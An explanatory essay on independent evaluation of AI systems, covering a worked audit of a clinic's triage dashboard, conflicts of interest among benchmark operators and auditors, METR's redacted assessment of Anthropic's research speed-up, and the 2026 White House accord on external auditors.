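| Recompute | The 90% is 180 of 200 urgent messages, but the dashboard dropped 200 messages that failed to load, 10 of them urgent |
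| Rerun | The claim to catch at least 80% survives in 7 of 12 combinations: all 6 that count late flags, but only 1 of the 6 that require a flag before staff open the message |
| Known answers | A fake system that flags every message gets a perfect result, because the dashboard doesn't show false alarms |
| Relabel | Nurses find that 20 of the 200 "urgent" messages were not urgent, and that the dashboard overlooked some that were |
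| Author's advantage | The supplier wrote half of the test messages; its system scored 92% on those and 78% on the clinic's, while the competitor's scored 80% and 78% |
| Swap the grader | With another company's grader, the supplier's 6-point lead becomes 5 points |
| Several laboratories | Two laboratories using the supplier's special settings get 84% and 85%; one using the settings clinics receive gets 76% |

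The relabelling changes the main figure most. The nurses review all 200 messages that the dashboard labelled urgent and confirm 180, of which the system had flagged 170. They also review a random tenth of the other 3,800 messages and find 4 urgent ones, of which the system had flagged 1. Scaling up gives an estimated 40 more urgent messages, 10 of them flagged, so the system caught about 180 of 220. Including the 10 urgent messages that never loaded, it caught about 180 of 230, or 78%. Four messages are a weak basis for an estimate of 40, so the nurses should review more before anyone relies on the exact figure.

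The supplier's system loses its lead over the competitor's when both are tested on the clinic's own messages. The supplier's system scored 14 points higher on messages the supplier wrote than on the clinic's, while the competitor's scored 2 points higher. The 12-point difference is the author's advantage. Very little of the lead comes from the grader.

The clinic can now ask for specific changes, starting with a count of false alarms and the settings used in the test. If the supplier had refused to share its logs, the clinic could still have relabelled messages from its own records and run the system on new ones.

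### Who checks the auditor's tool

The dashboard's auditor also used tools, including a grid of definitions, a group of nurses and another company's grader. Someone could ask for an audit of those tools, and then for an audit of that audit.

Some checks require little trust in another evaluator. Anyone can add up the successes in a log. The creator of a simulated model sets its quality, so the correct score can be calculated. An auditor's own software should pass the same tests before anyone trusts it to find faults in a supplier's.

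When the correct answer isn't known in advance, auditors can compare tools that are unlikely to fail in the same way. *SemVerBench* took its correct answers from two independently written programs for each set of version rules and kept a question only if they agreed. If each program is wrong on 2% of yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 0.04%. But if a confusing passage in the rules misleads both programs on 1% of questions, at least 1% of the benchmark's answers will be wrong, and comparing the programs won't reveal those errors. Dropping the questions on which the programs disagree may also remove some of the hardest ones.

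Agreement between evaluation tools is better evidence when the tools have different owners. Tools from a maker, a competitor and a university are less likely to share code and data, or to be built with the same motives, than ten tools from one company.

Comparing a maker's tool with a critic's can reveal a gap that nobody would have known about from the maker's tool alone. An auditor can then trace where the gap comes from. Suppose the maker's tool gives an alarm an AUROC of 0.85 and the critic's gives it 0.65. The critic then applies the maker's definition of the outcome to the same patients and gets 0.79. The definition accounts for 0.14 of the gap, and the remaining 0.06 must come from something else, such as the patients or the time window. These shares can depend on the order in which the parts are swapped.

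*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison on a large scale. Social scientists normally check a new test against an established one, but few if any AI benchmarks have been checked enough to serve as the standard. The researchers therefore ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks meant to measure the same aspect of safety often ranked the models quite differently. Among benchmarks of ability, the rankings from tests of different skills, such as knowledge and reasoning, agreed about as well as those from tests of the same skill.

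The accuracy score on BBQ, a widely used set of questions about social bias, seems to measure reasoning more than bias. Its ranking of models was closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. Desai and colleagues note that this score is often the only bias result in companies' recent model releases. A company could therefore present an improvement in reasoning as an improvement in fairness, perhaps without realising it.

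A weak correlation between two benchmarks doesn't show that either is wrong. Two bias tests may disagree because one measures insults and the other measures unequal treatment, both of which are reasonable things to measure. Auditors can't use simulated models or planted faults to determine which kind of bias a buyer should care about. They can only report what each tool counts as bias and how the rankings differ.

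## Rules that separate the evaluator from the evaluated

Even an auditor who knows all the right technical checks needs permission to run them and freedom to publish what they find. People often call an evaluator independent simply because it is a separate organisation, but independence involves at least five questions:

- Who chooses the evaluator?
- Who pays for the work?
- Who picks the test?
- Who controls access to the product and its data?
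- Who can withhold the results?

An evaluator can do well on some of these and badly on others. Epoch AI, for example, could publish any company's score on FrontierMath but needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI had paid for the problems.

The table compares five arrangements. MLPerf is a set of speed tests for AI hardware and software, SEAL is Scale AI's ranking of AI models, and METR is a non-profit that tests advanced models. Under the White House accord, six AI companies are to hire outside auditors.

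| | Chooses the evaluator | Pays | Picks the test | Controls access | Can withhold results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's face recognition tests | Government | Government | NIST | Vendor, by deciding whether to enter | NIST |
| MLPerf | Each company tests its own products | Each company | Committees that include competitors | Each company | Each company, until publication |
| SEAL | Scale AI | Scale AI, which also sells data to AI companies | Scale AI | AI company | Scale AI |
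| METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic | METR and Anthropic, by agreement | METR, with free use of Anthropic's models | METR, working largely from Anthropic's data | Anthropic | Anthropic, for non-public information |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Each company | Presumably each company | No announced rule | Each company | No announced rule |

### Why payment is only part of the problem

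Imagine an evaluator that expects to earn $2 million from a company over the next few years. A critical report would bring a 50% chance of losing that work, so honesty costs $1 million on average. If outsiders discovered that the evaluator had been lenient, it would lose $10 million of other business, but the chance of discovery is only 5%. Leniency therefore costs $500,000 on average, and an evaluator that cared only about money would choose it. In general, leniency pays when:

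q × V > d × L

Here V is the value of the future work, q is the chance that a critical report ends it, d is the chance of discovery, and L is the loss from discovery.

If someone other than the company assigns the evaluator, q falls to zero, and the company can pay a fixed fee without gaining influence. If inspectors repeat enough of the work to raise d above 10%, the evaluator earns more by reporting honestly, even when the company hires the evaluator. The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors changed both sides of the inequality.

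Even an evaluator that accepts no fee may need the company to give it access again next year, and it may soften its report for that reason.

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, proposed minimum conditions for independent work. As Dave and colleagues describe them, the conditions cover access to models, stepping aside from an assessment because of a conflict of interest, and pay that depends on the result. These conditions address serious problems, but a rule against such pay removes only the bonus for a good report. The evaluator can still hope that the company will hire it again.

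### Government testers and rival companies

NIST's face recognition tests come closest to full independence. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) describes how the agency keeps its test data secret, often even after a test is over. Any vendor can take part, and NIST, which sells no competing product, tests all the algorithms on the same data under the same conditions. It then publishes reports that rank the vendors and analyse their errors, including differences between demographic groups.

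A vendor can still decline to take part, or submit an algorithm that differs from the product it sells. A police force also can't use NIST's results to judge whether its own threshold is sensible. And NIST has an easier job than the people who test sepsis models, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't, whereas experts disagree about what counts as sepsis.

MLCommons, an industry consortium with academic members, relies on competitors to check one another's results. It runs MLPerf, which measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models. The consortium's members, many of which sell competing chips, agree on the rules. Each company tests its own system and submits the results, which the other entrants can examine and challenge before publication.

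Everyone involved has a stake, but a rival chip maker has both the expertise to spot an unfair trick and a strong reason to report it. This check is weaker when competitors share an interest, since they may all prefer a test that makes the whole industry look good, and customers have less say in the rules than suppliers do. A company can also skip tests it expects to lose or withdraw an entry before publication. Shared interests are a bigger worry for MLCommons' safety benchmark, AILuminate, because every developer gains if AI models in general look safe.

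### Companies that sell data and run tests

Scale AI keeps SEAL's questions secret so that companies can't train their models on them. But it also sells training data to some of the companies whose models it ranks. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) names OpenAI and Cohere among Scale AI's customers, and argues that an evaluator with such clients has a reason to design tests that suit their models.

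They also describe two problems that could arise even if everyone acts in good faith. The company may use similar questions for training and testing, and it may employ the same people to write example answers for clients and later to grade the models. Those people will tend to prefer answers that resemble their own.

Bansal and Maini simulated the second problem with two imaginary data companies, Alpha and Beta. GPT-4o played Alpha's staff and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played Beta's. Each answered 10,000 questions, and the researchers trained model A on Alpha's answers and model B on Beta's. Both models then answered 805 new questions, and each company's staff chose the better answer in each pair.

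| | Preferred model A | Preferred model B | A's lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha's staff (GPT-4o) | 407 | 396 | 7 |
| Beta's staff (Claude) | 314 | 489 | −81 |

Each company's client came first in that company's ranking, although neither company had leaked a test question. The experiment used AI models in place of people, so the size of the effect may differ for human graders.

Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude. The percentages differ only because they come from dividing the same number, 93, by different totals. GPT-4o chose model A 93 more times than Claude did, so Claude necessarily chose model B 93 more times than GPT-4o did. The gap therefore doesn't reflect a difference between the graders, although Bansal and Maini suggest it may. All of the bias could belong to one grader, and finding out would require another grader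 with no stake in either model.

They propose that private evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" listing their business ties, and that companies separate their sales and testing staff, as banks do. Readers could use the statement to see which rankings to doubt, but not how much to doubt them. Separating the staff would address shared graders more directly, though the company as a whole would still profit from pleasing its clients.

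Scale AI has reasonable defences. According to Truong and colleagues, it has subject experts design and review its tests, excludes models that may already have seen the questions, and plans outside review. But Wohnig and colleagues object that the owner of any private benchmark alone controls access, updates and scoring.

### What to keep secret

Truong and colleagues propose publishing which ability a benchmark should measure and the evidence that it does so, while keeping private its questions, its answers, the rule for marking a response correct and the method of combining marks into a score. They point to the SAT, the American college admissions test, whose owner keeps the questions private but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

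Test questions are harder to keep secret in AI evaluations than in school exams. A student may remember a few questions, but an evaluator who tests a model through its developer's online service has to send the developer every question in full, and the developer could store them all. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend replacing questions regularly.

The proposal is inconsistent about scoring rules. Truong and colleagues include thresholds and marking rules in the content to hide, but elsewhere in the paper they include scoring criteria in what to disclose. Disclosure is the better choice when the evaluator has a stake in the result. If Iterate.ai had kept its marking rule secret, readers could not have known that GLM-5.2 came last partly because it wrapped valid answers in ordinary prose.

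One argument for hiding some of the scoring is that companies that know exactly how a test weights each skill can neglect the skills that count for little. One solution, from economic research that Truong and colleagues cite, is to announce two possible sets of weights and choose between them at random. For example, an evaluator could announce that coding will count for either 70% or 30% of the score, then toss a coin after companies have submitted their models. Companies would have a reason to improve at both coding and the other skills, and readers would still learn which weights produced the ranking.

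Outsiders can also check secret questions after a test has been used. Wohnig and colleagues designed PeerBench, a system in which evaluators publish a hash of each test before using it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different code. When the evaluators later release some of the questions, anyone can confirm that they haven't been changed. PeerBench would retire a fixed share of questions after every round, and a network of reviewers would check new ones.

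Keeping benchmark questions secret does not guarantee more useful scores. Dave and colleagues simulated a market of AI developers, evaluators, customers, funders and regulators. In the simulation, hiding the questions and their weights brought scores closer to customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few. Both effects are possibilities to investigate, and the simulation can't show how large either would be in the real market.

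### Independent testing for hospitals

Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, said in 2024 that he knew of no American health system that could adequately validate AI products. Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* reported that the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) was planning a network of "assurance labs" to do this. Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, wanted the labs to have no "commercial entanglements" with the vendors whose products they tested.

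CHAI has more than 3,000 members, including technology companies, health systems and patient advocates. Critics object that large companies that sell medical AI, such as Google and Microsoft, could influence the standards for judging it. Using a laboratory with no ties to a vendor would not fully answer this objection, because the laboratory might still use a test plan the vendor helped write. But a coalition without developers would lack people who know how the products work. Publishing who proposed and who opposed each requirement would let outsiders look for signs of influence.

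Anderson's condition would also be hard to meet for Epic's products. Many large American hospitals run on Epic's software, so a laboratory based at one of them may depend on the company whose model it is testing.

US rules have focused on disclosure. Starting in January 2025, a federal regulation known as HTI-1 required makers of certified health record software to give customers 31 kinds of information about the predictive tools they supplied. This included who funded a tool's development, how well it performed and who had tested it externally. But suppliers could state that they had no external results, so the regulation did not require independent testing. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider effort to deregulate health software. Without them, hospitals would have to demand the information in their contracts, which is easier for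 large buyers than small ones.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed recent example of outside evaluation in AI is METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly to analyse data.

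METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It added that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

This estimate relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of an index of AI ability created by Epoch AI. METR therefore used a tool adapted by the company it was assessing, but it also checked the result. The index gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, while other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

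Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR published its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other AI developers move faster.

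That reason is plausible and also commercially convenient. A high figure advertises Anthropic's progress but also suggests greater risk, so the company could benefit from either a high or a low result. Readers therefore can't tell from the redactions whether they skewed what the public saw, or in which direction.

METR's access did reveal something that outsiders could not have found. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement matched the central estimate but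 left out how close it was to 2 and how uncertain it was.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This means METR was free to disagree with Anthropic in public, even though it couldn't show all of its evidence.

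### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of protection: internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee everything. The accord creates no new legal duties. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" but the government announced no way to enforce it.

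The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In December they agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

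There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* has each company "hire an external auditor". Each company therefore chooses its own auditor and presumably pays it, though the statement doesn't mention payment. This resembles the system in Gujarat before the experiment, except that the AI auditors have no regulator to report to. In terms of the inequality above, the auditor may have a lot of future work to lose, and nobody is assigned to repeat its tests.

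The order of the dates adds to the problem because a company can hire its auditor a month before the independent board committee first meets, so the committee may have no part in the choice. The company also has until the end of January to set the minimum standards for its controls. If the auditor helps write them, it will later judge its own work, and if it doesn't, it may have to judge the company against whatever standards the company chose.

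In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, similarly criticises the accord for not defining who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep their promise with assessments of very different quality. An auditor might also agree to examine only a few controls, and customers might then mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole system.

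Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of business relationships and independent review of auditors' work. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments and could gain customers from such rules, but the omissions Desai identified are real.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as a start. The companies could fix several of its weaknesses without waiting for a law. For example, each board committee could choose the auditor and decide whether to renew its contract. The auditor could publish the scope of its work and whether it disagreed with management.

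### What independence costs

Stricter separation can leave an evaluator with less to evaluate. If METR had refused to accept redactions, Anthropic might not have shown it the private report, and the public would not have learned how close the estimate was to 2. NIST can insist on its own terms because it needs only a vendor's algorithm and its own photographs. An evaluator studying a company's internal controls can't insist in the same way because it needs information that the company holds.

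Different companies may also accept different terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read non-public evidence for its first Frontier Risk Report. According to METR, the companies could decide which of that evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. If an evaluator publishes the terms it received from each company, readers can see which company allowed the least.

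Expertise is a second constraint. Desai notes that people who understand how models behave may know little about auditing a company's controls, and vice versa. Evaluators' methods may also be out of date, since Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than those methods. Barring anyone who has ever worked for an AI company would exclude many of the people best able to find a fault. Requiring evaluators to recuse themselves from assessments of a former employer would exclude far fewer.

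Outside evaluation also takes time. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, almost four months later. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, it could by then have made progress that would previously have taken more than seven months. A review published after release can correct the record, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release. If fees are high, small developers may also be unable to afford an assessment that large ones can easily buy.

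Evaluators have stakes of their own even when companies don't pay them. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it free access to models. It would lose much of its ability to do this work if they stopped cooperating. An evaluator that depends on donors who worry about AI could have the opposite incentive, since an alarming result may attract more support than a reassuring one.

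METR's record gives some reassurance that an evaluator can criticize a company without losing access. METR (2026) concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about risk. Three months later, Anthropic again gave METR extensive access. This doesn't show how other companies would react to criticism, and METR's later report still depended on what Anthropic allowed it to publish.

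A government body, or a small panel with no ties to METR or Anthropic, could reduce that dependence without making trade secrets public. It would read the unredacted assessment and say publicly whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions and whether each redaction was necessary. Anthropic would have to trust a few more people with its secrets, and the reviewers would need enough technical knowledge to disagree with METR.
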